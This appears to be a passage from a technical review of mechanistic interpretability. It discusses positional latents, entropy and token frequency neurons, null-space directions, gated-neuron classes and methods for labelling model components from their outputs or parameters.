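The most informative experiment moved the latents' activations instead of deleting them. When the researchers replaced each patch's positional activations with those of the same patch in another image, classification accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. When they exchanged the activations between different patches of the same image, accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points more than in the first swap. Only the second swap gives patches the wrong position, so the damage comes from the wrong position rather than from swapping itself. The classifier relabelled one image of a coffee pot as a "water jug", although no pixel had changed.

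The identified latents don't contain all the position information that can be read from the model. The SAE leaves some of the residual stream unexplained, and when the researchers added this remainder back, the classifier could again read the exact position 57 to 93 per cent of the time. Accuracy on images was still 16 to 22 points lower, so the identified latents account for most of the position information that the model uses to classify images.

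Instead of adding a position vector, four other models used rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer by an angle that depends on the row or column. The team found no comparable latents in these models. The most selective latents scored at most 3.4, compared with averages of 5.2 to 9.8 in the models with position vectors. The SAEs also worked less well on the rotary models, so the absence of such latents from the results is not strong evidence on its own.

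Better evidence comes from switching the rotations off in the first six of twelve blocks and leaving them on in the last six. The later blocks rebuilt 50 to 71 per cent of the lost spatial structure, whereas the models with position vectors never recovered it after losing their positional latents. The attention heads that rebuild this structure are therefore the better targets for a position label in a rotary model. The majority of the heads that contributed most to the rebuilding restored mainly rows or mainly columns.

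Language models with rotary encoding can have positional latents. Gemma 2 uses rotary encoding, and Sun and colleagues found latents throughout the model that track distance from the start of the text. Rotations give only the offset between two places, so a model needs a fixed reference point to work out an absolute position. The rotary vision models relied on the edge of the image, and position was much easier to read there than in the middle. A language model can use the first token as its reference point, since every later token can attend to it.

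## Components that adjust the confidence of the output

A few components near the output mainly change how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates it already has, whereas copying and suppressing heads raise or lower the probability of particular tokens. For example, these components might reduce the probability of the top word from 90 to 70 per cent. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds. Entropy neurons shrink all the logits by a common factor, while token frequency neurons shift each logit by an amount that depends on how common the token is in general.

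### How an entropy neuron works

Two earlier studies found neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with unusually large output weights that hardly favoured any token over another. One study guessed that these neurons added a constant bias. The other, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that increasing their activations affected the entropy of the output more than increasing those of other neurons, and named them entropy neurons. Their large weights were puzzling because training penalises large weights, so weights usually stay large only if they improve the model's predictions.

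Stolfo and colleagues' explanation depends on the final normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size:

1. The neuron becomes active and adds a long vector to the residual stream.
2. The vector points almost entirely in directions that the unembedding nearly ignores, so it adds almost nothing to any logit directly.
3. The residual stream is now longer, so the final normalization divides it by a larger number.
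4. All the logits shrink by the same factor, and the softmax turns them into flatter probabilities.

Suppose the residual stream has length 10, all of it in directions that the unembedding reads, and the resulting logits are 2, 1 and 0. The neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to these directions. By Pythagoras, the new length is √(100 + 300) = 20. The normalization therefore divides by twice as much, which halves the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0. The most likely token stays the same, but the probabilities go from 67, 24 and 9 per cent to 51, 31 and 19 per cent, and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02 nats.

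An entropy neuron can also make a prediction more confident, either by becoming less active or by writing a vector that cancels part of what is already in the ignored directions.

Flattening helps only when the model is too confident. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, halving the logits raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.68 if the top token is correct, and lowers it from 2.41 to 1.68 if the third token is correct.

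### Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores

A few directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream have almost no effect on the logits, even though the residual stream has only 768 entries and there are 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues found these directions with a singular value decomposition, which splits the residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value. The singular value measures how far a step of length 1 in that direction moves the logits overall. The values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction. They call the last dozen or so directions an "effective" null space because these directions still affect the logits slightly, whereas a true null space would not affect them at all.

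Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off entries of the residual stream, may enlarge this space by leading the model to store information redundantly. In a comparison of two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training had used dropout, the version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't show that entropy neurons need dropout.

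### Three measures for finding entropy neurons

The **variance of the logit projection** is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights w and each token's unembedding vector u(t). It measures how unequally the neuron affects the logits, which matters because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. Entropy neurons have a low variance and output weights with a large norm.

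**Share of the norm in the null space.** If V₀ contains the k directions with the smallest singular values, the share is

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

For GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues used k = 12. A vector in a random direction would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the null space, so their ρ is close to 1.

**Total and direct effect.** Replace the neuron's activation with its average and record the mean absolute change in the model's loss. This is the total effect, TE. Then do the same while holding the final normalization's divisor at its original value, which gives the direct effect, DE. The share of the effect that depends on the normalization is

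1 − DE/TE

If a neuron's total effect is 0.010 and its direct effect is 0.002, 80 per cent of the total effect is indirect. The team found a large gap between the total and direct effects for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, and no significant gap for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

The first two measures can be computed from the model's weights alone. The third also takes little compute for neurons in the last layer, because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after them. One can store the final residual stream from an ordinary run, change the neuron's contribution and recompute the probabilities without rerunning the rest of the model.

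Logit attribution also treats the divisor s as a constant. For an entropy neuron, this assumption leaves out most of the effect, and the top-ranked logits score only slightly higher than the rest.

### Evidence from other models

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 7B, ablating some last-layer neurons changed the entropy noticeably but rarely changed the top token. The normalization accounted for about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia and Gemma models.

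Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing the normalization from GPT-2. They replaced the divisor, which normally varies from token to token, with a constant. They did this one normalization at a time, fine-tuning the model after each step so that it could adapt. Ablating any of the top three entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalization.

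Fine-tuning caused some of the decline, since the neurons also had much weaker effects in a control model that kept its normalization. But the effects disappeared entirely only in the model without normalization. When the divisor is constant, a last-layer neuron can affect the output only through its direct contribution to the logits. The result therefore confirms that this contribution is negligible and shows that fine-tuning did not give the neurons another way to act.

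The model without normalization was overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this, since every layer had to work without normalization. Entropy neurons improve GPT-2's predictions, but the altered model, in which they do nothing, predicted web text nearly as well as the control model, with a loss only 0.025 higher.

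*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain why chatbots differ in confidence from the base models they come from, because the entropy neurons found in each overlapped heavily and had similar weights. To find them, the paper took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output weight vectors and kept the ten with the lowest logit variance.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Further training could change how often and how strongly a neuron is active without changing its output weights, and comparing weights would not detect this. The selection method also returns ten neurons for any model, whether or not they act through the normalization. Measuring the total and direct effects in both models would address both problems.

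### A direct effect on close choices

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) argues that the "null space" directions, despite their name, affect the prediction directly as well as through the normalization. A singular value weights the effect on every token equally, but a prediction depends mostly on the few plausible tokens.

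Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" 50 per cent each after "She poured the milk into the". Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.25 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.25 changes the probabilities to 62 and 38 per cent. Moving the logits of a thousand implausible tokens by 1 each would be a far larger change by the usual measure of distance, but it would barely change the prediction.

Xu tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. For each text, he replaced the part of the final residual stream in the bottom 5 per cent of directions with its average, holding the normalization's divisor fixed. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but altered the prediction several times as much on average. The top two candidates differed unusually strongly along these directions.

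Xu also replaced a text's bottom-direction content with that of another text, whose top token was the second most likely token for the first text. In almost every model, this moved the prediction towards that token more than random replacements did. These directions therefore contain information about which token to predict, as well as adding length.

Results for individual texts varied a lot around the average. Depending on the model, the total change in prediction was larger than with the random changes in only 47 to 68 per cent of texts, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

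Xu's results qualify the account of entropy neurons but do not overturn it. His band of directions is about five times as wide as the 1 per cent that Stolfo and colleagues used for most models, and he did not test individual neurons. The total and direct effects already measure the effect that concerns Xu, and the direct part was small in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B. In Pythia, more than half of the effect bypassed the normalization, so small direct changes to close choices between tokens could be part of the explanation. A Pythia entropy neuron should therefore not be labelled as having no effect on which token is chosen.

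### Hedging in repeated text

The clearest example of when an entropy neuron acts is neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the second copy, induction heads make the next token easy to predict, so the model becomes very confident and the neuron's activation rises. When the team held the activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

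The effect was smaller in natural text. In 1,000 web passages that each repeated a run of six tokens, removing the neuron's extra activity lowered the entropy by up to 20 per cent.

To test whether induction heads activate the neuron, the team forced individual heads to attend only to the first token, the usual attention sink for heads with little to contribute. Doing this to one induction head in layer 5 reduced the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Doing the same to two other induction heads made little difference on its own but reduced the activation further when combined with the first.

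In a second intervention, which is more useful for labelling, the team replaced the layer 5 head's output with its average output over repeated text. That average contains only what is common to all repetition, with no information about which token comes next. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so it seems to respond mainly to a signal that text is repeating, whatever the words are.

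Adding the same average during the first copy hardly activated the neuron, so the signal is not enough by itself. The heads' direct contribution to the neuron's input was also often negative, which suggests that later heads and MLPs convert the signal before it reaches the neuron.

The neuron can also activate without repetition. After "Mes" in one web passage, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy", as in "mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss. Across many tokens, its activity slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and prevented some of the largest losses on confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging.

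Another entropy neuron, number 2870, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition. Low confidence makes sense there because a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" may introduce someone else. It makes less sense once several words have matched. The labels "repeated text" and "entropy neuron" would fit both neurons but would not show the difference in timing.

*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) builds on this link to induction heads and suggests that entropy neurons may regulate copying more generally, including when a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. If so, the label's trigger would have to be broader than repetition.

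### Token frequency neurons

A model with little information about the next token can still make a reasonable guess from how common each token is. Stolfo and colleagues studied Pythia 410M, whose training data are public, and found that its output tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies when it was less confident. They then looked for neurons that move the output towards or away from those frequencies.

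Let p(t) be the frequency of token t in the training data. The frequency direction is a list of one number per token,

v(t) = ln p(t) − (the average of ln p over the vocabulary)

Adding c·v(t) to each token's logit multiplies its probability by p(t) to the power c, and the softmax then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The table shows the effect in a made-up example with three tokens, whose logits are 2, 1 and 0. One of the tokens, "the", is 100 times as common as each of the others.

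| | "quark" | "the" | "photon" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.83 |
| All logits halved | 51% | 31% | 19% | 1.02 |
| Frequency direction added, c = 0.1 | 58% | 34% | 8% | 0.88 |
| Frequency direction added, c = 0.25 | 44% | 51% | 6% | 0.87 |

Halving the logits raises the probability of both less likely tokens. Adding the frequency direction raises the probability of "the" alone, and adding enough of it changes the top token.

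To identify token frequency neurons, the team again compared total and direct effects, this time measuring the direct effect by ablating the neuron while holding the logits' component along v, the frequency direction, fixed. A neuron whose effect shrinks under this restriction works largely through that direction. The team found such neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons changed the output's distance from the token frequencies much more than token frequency neurons did.

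A label based on promoted tokens could be misleading for neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M. Its output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, yet when the neuron is more active, the model's output moves closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so suppressing them brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

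The neuron's effect on confidence also varies. It raises the entropy on ordinary text, but in the repeated-text experiment, removing its extra activity raised the entropy, so there it was making the model more confident. Subtracting the frequency direction can change the entropy either way. In the table's example, subtracting it with c = 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.76. If "the" were the top token and "quark" the second, the same subtraction would raise the entropy to 0.95. "Reduces confidence" would therefore be a poor label for this neuron, whose consistent effect is on common and rare tokens.

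The swap test distinguishes entropy neurons from token frequency neurons. If a text swaps "quark" and "the", and the model swaps their logits, an entropy neuron's effects on the two tokens also swap, but a token frequency neuron still adjusts the logit of "the" as that of a common token. Its direct effect is always the same list of numbers scaled by its activation, so it has fixed content of an unusual kind, namely the frequency table of the language. A pipeline could identify such a neuron by correlating its effects on all tokens with their log frequencies.

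### One direction for word frequency

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Direction of Ignorance* that the neurons are secondary to a single direction in the residual stream. Without running the model, they used ordinary least squares to find the vector d whose logits, u(t) · d, best match the logarithm of each token's frequency. The fit was good in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. It was poor in untrained Pythia models and improved early in training.

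They then split the final residual stream y, after normalization, into a part along d and a remainder at right angles to it:

y = λd + y′

The model's probability for token t is then roughly proportional to p(t)^λ times a factor that comes from y′. At λ = 1 the token frequencies have their full effect, and when λ is negative the model lowers the probability of common tokens. The prompt "In the Louvre, we can find the" gives a lower λ than "In this world, we can find the", which allows far more continuations.

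In 200 encyclopedia passages, λ started high and fell through the text. A neuron that writes along d could therefore pass the earlier test for tracking position in the text. Two controls show that position doesn't cause this fall. λ stayed high throughout when the team shuffled the tokens in each passage, and when they spliced two articles together, λ jumped at the join and then fell again.

On this view, any neuron or head affects the model's reliance on word frequency to the extent that it writes along d. Labellers can measure this simply by taking the dot product of d with the component's output weights. This measure would also find components other than last-layer neurons. Liu and colleagues also changed λ directly. Reducing it improved a small Llama model's results on school mathematics problems, while increasing it, or making changes of matched size in random directions, made them worse.

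Two vectors at right angles in the residual stream can have similar effects after a matrix acts on them, as with the key matrix of the answer selection head. The logits from y′ may therefore still be higher for common tokens, even when λ is zero.

### Null-space latents in Gemma 2 2B

Entropy neurons are individual neurons with recognisable weights. Sun and colleagues looked for the same mechanism among SAE latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They measured the share of each latent's encoder weight norm that lay in the ten directions the unembedding amplifies least, and called a latent null-space-aligned if this share was above 0.2. Only about 65 of the 16,000 latents (0.4 per cent) met this threshold, and three quarters of these were active on more than a tenth of all tokens.

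The cut-off is generous, because a vector with 0.2 of its length in those ten directions has only 4 per cent of its squared length there. Most of what such a latent reads may therefore lie outside them. In addition, the encoder weights describe what a latent reads, whereas ρ for an entropy neuron describes what the neuron writes.

The two usual sources for a label do not work for these latents. The texts that activate them show no pattern that a reader can easily name. The tokens they promote are mostly "under-trained", meaning that they appeared so rarely in training that the model learned little about them. These tokens probably rank highest because ordinary tokens differ very little along the latents' directions.

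Standard scoring also works poorly for these components. If a latent is active on a tenth of tokens, and these are spread evenly, about 97 per cent of 32-token excerpts contain at least one active token. Detection scoring would then have few inactive excerpts to compare with the active ones.

Ablation was more informative. Sun and colleagues took the latents with a share above 0.3, keeping one from each opposite pair, and measured how much the output's entropy changed when they removed each latent's decoder direction. Ablating some of these latents changed the entropy far more than ablating any of 50 randomly chosen ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. It belongs to the pair described earlier, whose combined activation follows the model's uncertainty. The effect was much smaller when the team held the final normalization's divisor fixed, so the direction works largely as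 an entropy neuron does, by changing the length of the residual stream.

Other null-space latents had almost no effect on the entropy. The team speculates that some of them carry the signal behind attention sinks. So a latent with a large share of its weights in the null space is worth testing for an effect on confidence, but that share alone isn't enough to justify a label.

### Functional labels for confidence components

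The table pairs a functional label for each kind of component with the label an explainer might plausibly write from the usual evidence. As before, the labels are illustrations.

| Component | Label from the usual evidence | Functional label |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy neuron (GPT-2 Small, 2378) | "repeated phrases" | during repetition and at some other confident predictions, shrinks [all logits] by a common factor; rarely changes the top token |
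| Token frequency neuron (Pythia 410M, 417) | "rare words" | when active, lowers [each token's logit] in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, relative to the average |
| Null-space latents with an effect on entropy (Gemma 2 2B, 13748 and 14325) | "various common words" | a pair that follows the model's uncertainty about the next token and changes the spread of the probabilities, largely through the final normalization |
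| Null-space latent with no effect on entropy | "various common words" | none yet; partly aligned with directions that the unembedding amplifies little |

The descriptions of effects are more complete than those of triggers. Stolfo and colleagues report that neuron 417 is more active in repeated text, but they give no general rule for when it is active. For the Gemma pair, the best predictor of activity is the entropy of the model's output, which doesn't appear in any excerpt. A pipeline could print that entropy beside each token, as it could print position numbers for components that track position. An explainer might then notice that the activations rise and fall with the entropy.

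## Describing a component by what it reads and what it writes

Most of the functional labels so far came from researchers who studied a single component at length. To label components in bulk, we need to know what information a label must contain and where to get each piece. The table lists five parts of a label and fills them in for L10H7, the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small.

| Part | Question | Answer for L10H7 |
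|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When does it act? | when the model is about to predict a token that already occurs in the text |
| Operation | What does it do? | lowers a logit |
| Operand | To what? | [the token the model was about to repeat] |
| Effect | What changes in the output? | the repeated token becomes less likely and its competitors more likely |
| Range of validity | Where does the description hold? | on web text, but not for many function words such as "of" |

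The range of text matters because a description can fit the text it came from and fail elsewhere. "Selects the correct answer to a multiple-choice question" seemed to describe the answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5, but researchers found that the description didn't fit when they examined the head on general text.

### Six classes of gated neuron

Gerstner and Schütze supply the operation, using only a neuron's weights. Their classes apply to gated neurons, the kind in Llama, Gemma and many other recent models. A gated neuron has three weight vectors: a gate vector g, an input vector r and an output vector w. It computes

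a = f(g · x) · (r · x)

and adds a·w to the residual stream. The function f is close to zero when g · x is negative, so the gate mostly controls whether the neuron acts at all. The sign of r · x then determines whether the neuron adds w or subtracts it.

Two cosine similarities determine the class. The cosine between r and w shows whether the neuron writes along the direction it reads. Only the size of the cosine between g and w matters, not its sign. Reversing both r and w flips that sign but leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel.

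Gerstner and Schütze treat a cosine as nonzero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5. In their running example, one direction in the residual stream means that the next token is "review", and another means that a verb is expected.

| Class | cos(r, w) | Size of cos(g, w) | What the neuron does in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | if "review" is present, adds more of it |
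| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | if "review" is present, subtracts it |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | if a verb is expected, strengthens the evidence for or against "review", whichever is present |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | if a verb is expected, weakens that evidence |
| Proportional change | near 0 | above 0.5 | if "review" is present, adds more of it the more strongly a verb is expected, and subtracts it if a verb is ruled out |
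| Orthogonal output | near 0 | below 0.5 | writes something other than the two things it reads |

Suppose g · x is 3 and r · x is 2 for a conditional enrichment neuron. Llama models use Swish for f, so f(3) is 2.86. The activation is therefore 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times a vector close to "review". If r · x were −2, meaning the evidence was against "review", the activation would be −5.7 and the neuron would make "review" even less likely.

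Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 models from six families and found that, in all of them, the median cosine between r and w is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the final layers. They conclude that enrichment dominates the early-middle layers and that late layers tend towards depletion.

Those phrases describe a shift in the median, not what most neurons do. In Llama 3.2 3B, three quarters of all neurons have orthogonal output. More than 80 per cent of the rest are conditional enrichment neurons, concentrated in the early-middle layers. Relatively few neurons in the late layers fall outside the orthogonal output class, and those that do are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

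The threshold also divides a continuous range. Many orthogonal output neurons are in the same cluster as the conditional enrichment neurons but fall short of the cut-off. A cosine of 0.5 is far above chance, since two random vectors with 3,000 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But at 0.5, only a quarter of w's squared length lies along r, so even an enrichment neuron may mostly write something new.

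This ordering across layers doesn't hold in older models without gates. Neurons that write in the opposite direction to the one they read are mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, and the token detectors in OPT that suppress the tokens that activate them are also mostly in earlier layers.

### What a neuron's weights leave out

A neuron's class doesn't specify what the neuron operates on, and only roughly indicates what activates it. To find these details for six neurons in OLMo 7B, one from each class, Gerstner and Schütze projected the weight vectors onto the vocabulary and searched 20 million tokens of training text for strong activations. The orthogonal output neuron detects that a word for a place should come next and promotes "there". Its strongest activation is on "here or". The proportional change neuron promotes "when" through negative activations.

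The class names of two of the six neurons can mislead. One is the conditional enrichment neuron, which promotes "well", for instance after "Oh". Its gate and input vectors both detect "well", even though they are nearly at right angles, which would suggest two separate conditions, like "review" and "a verb is expected". Two vectors at right angles can both be fairly close to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1).

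Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. If both vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would activate positively across half the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activation is clearly positive only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive, so it detects its concept more precisely. A label listing two conditions for such a neuron would be wrong.

The depletion neuron is harder to label because its effect can be the opposite of what its class implies. Its input vector r points towards "again", while its gate vector g and output vector point away from it, so one might label it "suppresses [again]". But when "again" is a plausible continuation, as it is after "once", g · x is slightly negative, and Swish returns a small negative number instead of zero. If g · x is −1 and r · x is 1, the activation is −0.27. The neuron then subtracts a vector that points away from "again", which makes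 "again" more likely.

Gerstner and Schütze chose the six neurons for their clear effects on particular tokens, and all six are in the last layers, so they are not typical. A neuron's weights also can't show how often it is active or whether the model depends on it. The paper proposes that conditional enrichment neurons help the model recall facts by adding related concepts, and that depletion neurons remove what the next prediction doesn't need, but it leaves the ablations that could test this to later work.

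The classes capture one kind of computational role, amplifying or suppressing something already in the residual stream. They don't cover attention heads, so they miss copying between positions. A positional neuron or an entropy neuron would receive one of the six names, but none of the names refers to position or the final normalization.

### Descriptions drawn from outputs

A component's operand and effect are easier to find from how it changes the model's predictions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of writing labels from this evidence, for both neurons and SAE latents.

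**VocabProj** projects the component's output vector onto the vocabulary and gives the explainer the 50 most promoted and the 50 most suppressed tokens.

**TokenChange** fixes the component at a high activation while the model processes 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then gives the explainer the tokens whose logits changed most on average. These changes include effects that pass through later layers, which VocabProj ignores.

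The team estimated that either method needs less than 1 per cent of the computation required to collect activating texts for the MLP of Gemma 2 2B.

Two tests compared these labels with ordinary ones written from activating texts. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not. The label passes if the first five produce a higher average activation. In the output test, the model containing the component continues three openings, such as "I think", with the component held at four different strengths. A judge then sees these 12 texts and two other sets, produced by steering random components, and has to pick the set that matches the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

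For SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, labels from activating texts passed the output test 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for VocabProj labels and 54.9 per cent for TokenChange labels. The table gives input test results, then output test results, for three other sets of latents. Most figures have a margin of error of two to three points.

| SAE latents | Activating texts | VocabProj | Both kinds of evidence |
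|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4%; 49.6% | 20.2%; 48.2% | 62.1%; 45.8% |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 44.4%; 44.1% | 23.7%; 42.8% | 59.6%; 47.2% |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP | 39.7%; 34.0% | 6.3%; 38.3% | 51.2%; 38.1% |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that labels drawn from outputs capture a component's effects better than labels drawn from activating texts. That holds for the Gemma latents, but in the first two rows of the table VocabProj does no better than activating texts on the output test. The gains are more consistent on the input test, where adding the promoted and suppressed tokens to the activating texts raised the pass rate by 6 to 15 points. Some of this gain may be due to label length. When comparing ways of combining the evidence, the team suggests that a longer label gives the sentence-writing model more chances to include a word that activates the component.

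A functional label needs to cover both what a component reads and what it writes. For example, one component is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Describing only one side would leave out either the trigger or the effect. The combined label, "in business settings, promotes [war]", includes both and fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The team compared the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma latents, considering only descriptions that passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 latents and covered different aspects that made sense together for 23. For another 23, the output description was more general, and for the remaining 13 there was no clear relation.

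Output descriptions can also suggest a trigger where none is known. The team took 1,850 Gemma latents that had never been active in Neuronpedia's data and built prompts from the tokens each latent promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the residual-stream latents but only 9 per cent of the MLP latents. Most of the latents that activated needed only a start-of-text marker and one such token. The test does not show what activates them in ordinary text.

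The labels and the output test don't distinguish promotion from suppression. Two of the four steering strengths are negative, so a latent that promotes years and one that suppresses them would produce similar sets of 12 texts, and the label "years" could pass the test for both. A label like this for the suppression neurons described earlier would omit the fact that they suppress.

Both methods also depend on the vocabulary. They suit components that act on a fixed set of words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect them to work poorly on positional components, whose content a list of tokens can't express. For entropy neurons and null-space latents, the token ranking is close to noise.

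Some pipelines let the explainer choose its evidence. *automating interpretability with agents* describes an agent that can look up the tokens a latent promotes, steer the model with the latent, and search for similar texts on which the latent is inactive. The agent then scores its own explanation and revises it. It could also check the direction of the latent's effect, if it looks for an effect.

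### Alphabet latents

Sun and colleagues use the term "alphabet latents" for latents like the one mentioned earlier, whose most affected tokens nearly all begin with R. To find these latents, they projected each latent's decoder direction onto the vocabulary and took the 100 most promoted and the 100 most suppressed tokens. A latent qualified if at least 90 tokens in either list began with the same character, ignoring spaces. In layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, 114 latents qualified.

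Activating texts are a poor source of labels for these latents. The R latent is active on 16 per cent of all tokens, and the letter that matters begins the next token, not the current one. An explainer looking at the marked tokens would see no common letter and probably no common subject. The pattern is obvious in the list of tokens the latent affects.

Several latents can share a letter. The broad ones mostly affect short tokens, such as "MM" and "mf". Others are narrower. One for tokens beginning with "Br" and another for those beginning with "Cur" are each active on only about 0.6 per cent of tokens. Twenty-one of the 114 latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and they make up a fifth of the latents in that layer that are active this often.

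"Promotes [tokens that begin with R]" is still an incomplete label. The selection rule accepts promotion or suppression, so someone has to check the direction for each latent. The top of the R list includes "getR", a fragment of computer code, so the latent may respond to an R that starts any part of a name. Because 100 tokens are a tiny part of Gemma's vocabulary, the list doesn't show whether the latent has the same effect on long words such as "restaurant". Averaging its effect over all tokens that begin with R would show how broadly the label applies.

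The label also leaves out what triggers the latent. The latent might be active when a word beginning with R is likely, or when the model might wrongly predict one. One could distinguish these cases by comparing the latent's activation with the total probability the model gives to R tokens.

Some pipelines would discard such labels even if they were correct. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to name groups of latents that contribute to a particular answer. Its clean-up prompt has the model dissolve any group whose name describes a syntactic role, a token pattern or a word prefix. This removes clutter when the question is about geography, but it could remove the latents that matter most when the prompt asks for a word beginning with R.

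### Tracing inputs and outputs across positions

VocabProj treats a component as if it affected only the prediction at its own position, and a list of marked tokens invites the same assumption about its trigger. *ADAG* calls this locality bias and measures both sides with gradients instead. For a neuron with activation a, the share due to the input token at position i is

x(i) · ∂a/∂x(i)

where x(i) is the token's embedding. The neuron's contribution to a possible next token t is a · ∂(logit of t)/∂a. Both numbers take account of paths through other layers and positions, though only approximately, because the method treats the attention weights and other nonlinear steps as fixed.

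The bias matters for most neurons. In a sample of 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for activations only in the first three layers. On the output side, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token position more than half the time.

*ADAG* describes groups of neurons and scores each description by how well a language model can use it to predict the measured values. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", automatic descriptions of inputs scored about as well as human ones (0.77 versus 0.78), and automatic descriptions of outputs scored better than human ones (0.81 versus 0.65).

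It was hardest to describe what activates a group when the group mainly promotes an answer. The automatic input descriptions for "say Austin", "say a capital" and "say a location" scored 0.57 on average, compared with 0.90 for the other five groups. Similarly, the reputation latent discussed earlier had a clear effect but was active wherever the model predicted words related to reputation. All the group descriptions come from one kind of question, so they are valid only for a narrow range of inputs.

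### Reading a head's operation from its parameters

Attention heads need a different approach to outputs because they have no fixed output vector. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, describe a head by a table of what it would write for every token it might attend to. The entry for a source token s and a target token t is

M(s, t) = u(t) · O V e(s)

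For most models, they first pass e(s) through the first MLP, as McDougall and colleagues did for L10H7. The row for "France" then ranks all tokens by how much the head promotes them when it attends to "France".

To test for an operation, Elhelo and Geva list pairs of source and target tokens that express it, such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo. A head's score is the share of pairs in which the target ranks near the top of the source's row, usually in the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama models. They tested 20 operations, including copying, giving a word's first letter, forming the past tense and translating into Spanish. Ranking each row from the bottom instead finds heads that suppress the target.

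A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15 per cent. This is a reasonable guard against chance, because random matrices with a similar spread of weights almost never score that high. But it is a low threshold for a label. A head in GPT-2 qualifies as "country to capital" if it gets only seven of the 43 countries right. The best head for capitals scored 97 per cent in Pythia 12B but only 49 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, so it would be useful to report the score with the label to show how much of the relation the head covers.

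The scores reflect what heads write when the model runs. Given sentences such as "This is a document about England", the heads in Llama 3.1 8B that scored highly for capitals also tended to promote "London", with a correlation of 0.85 across heads. The method was less reliable for a word's last letter, where the correlation was 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the rest of the sentence.

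Elhelo and Geva also ablated the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150 at once in most models and up to 250 in Llama 3.1 70B. In Pythia 12B, this reduced accuracy on capitals from 97 per cent to zero and hardly changed accuracy on control tasks. Ablating random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95 per cent. For comparatives such as "big" and "bigger", accuracy fell from 91 to 20 per cent, but accuracy on the control tasks also fell, from 92 to 63 per cent, so some of those heads evidently contribute to other tasks. Because the ablated groups can include heads well below the 15 per cent threshold, the results support the ranking of heads more than the label of any one head.

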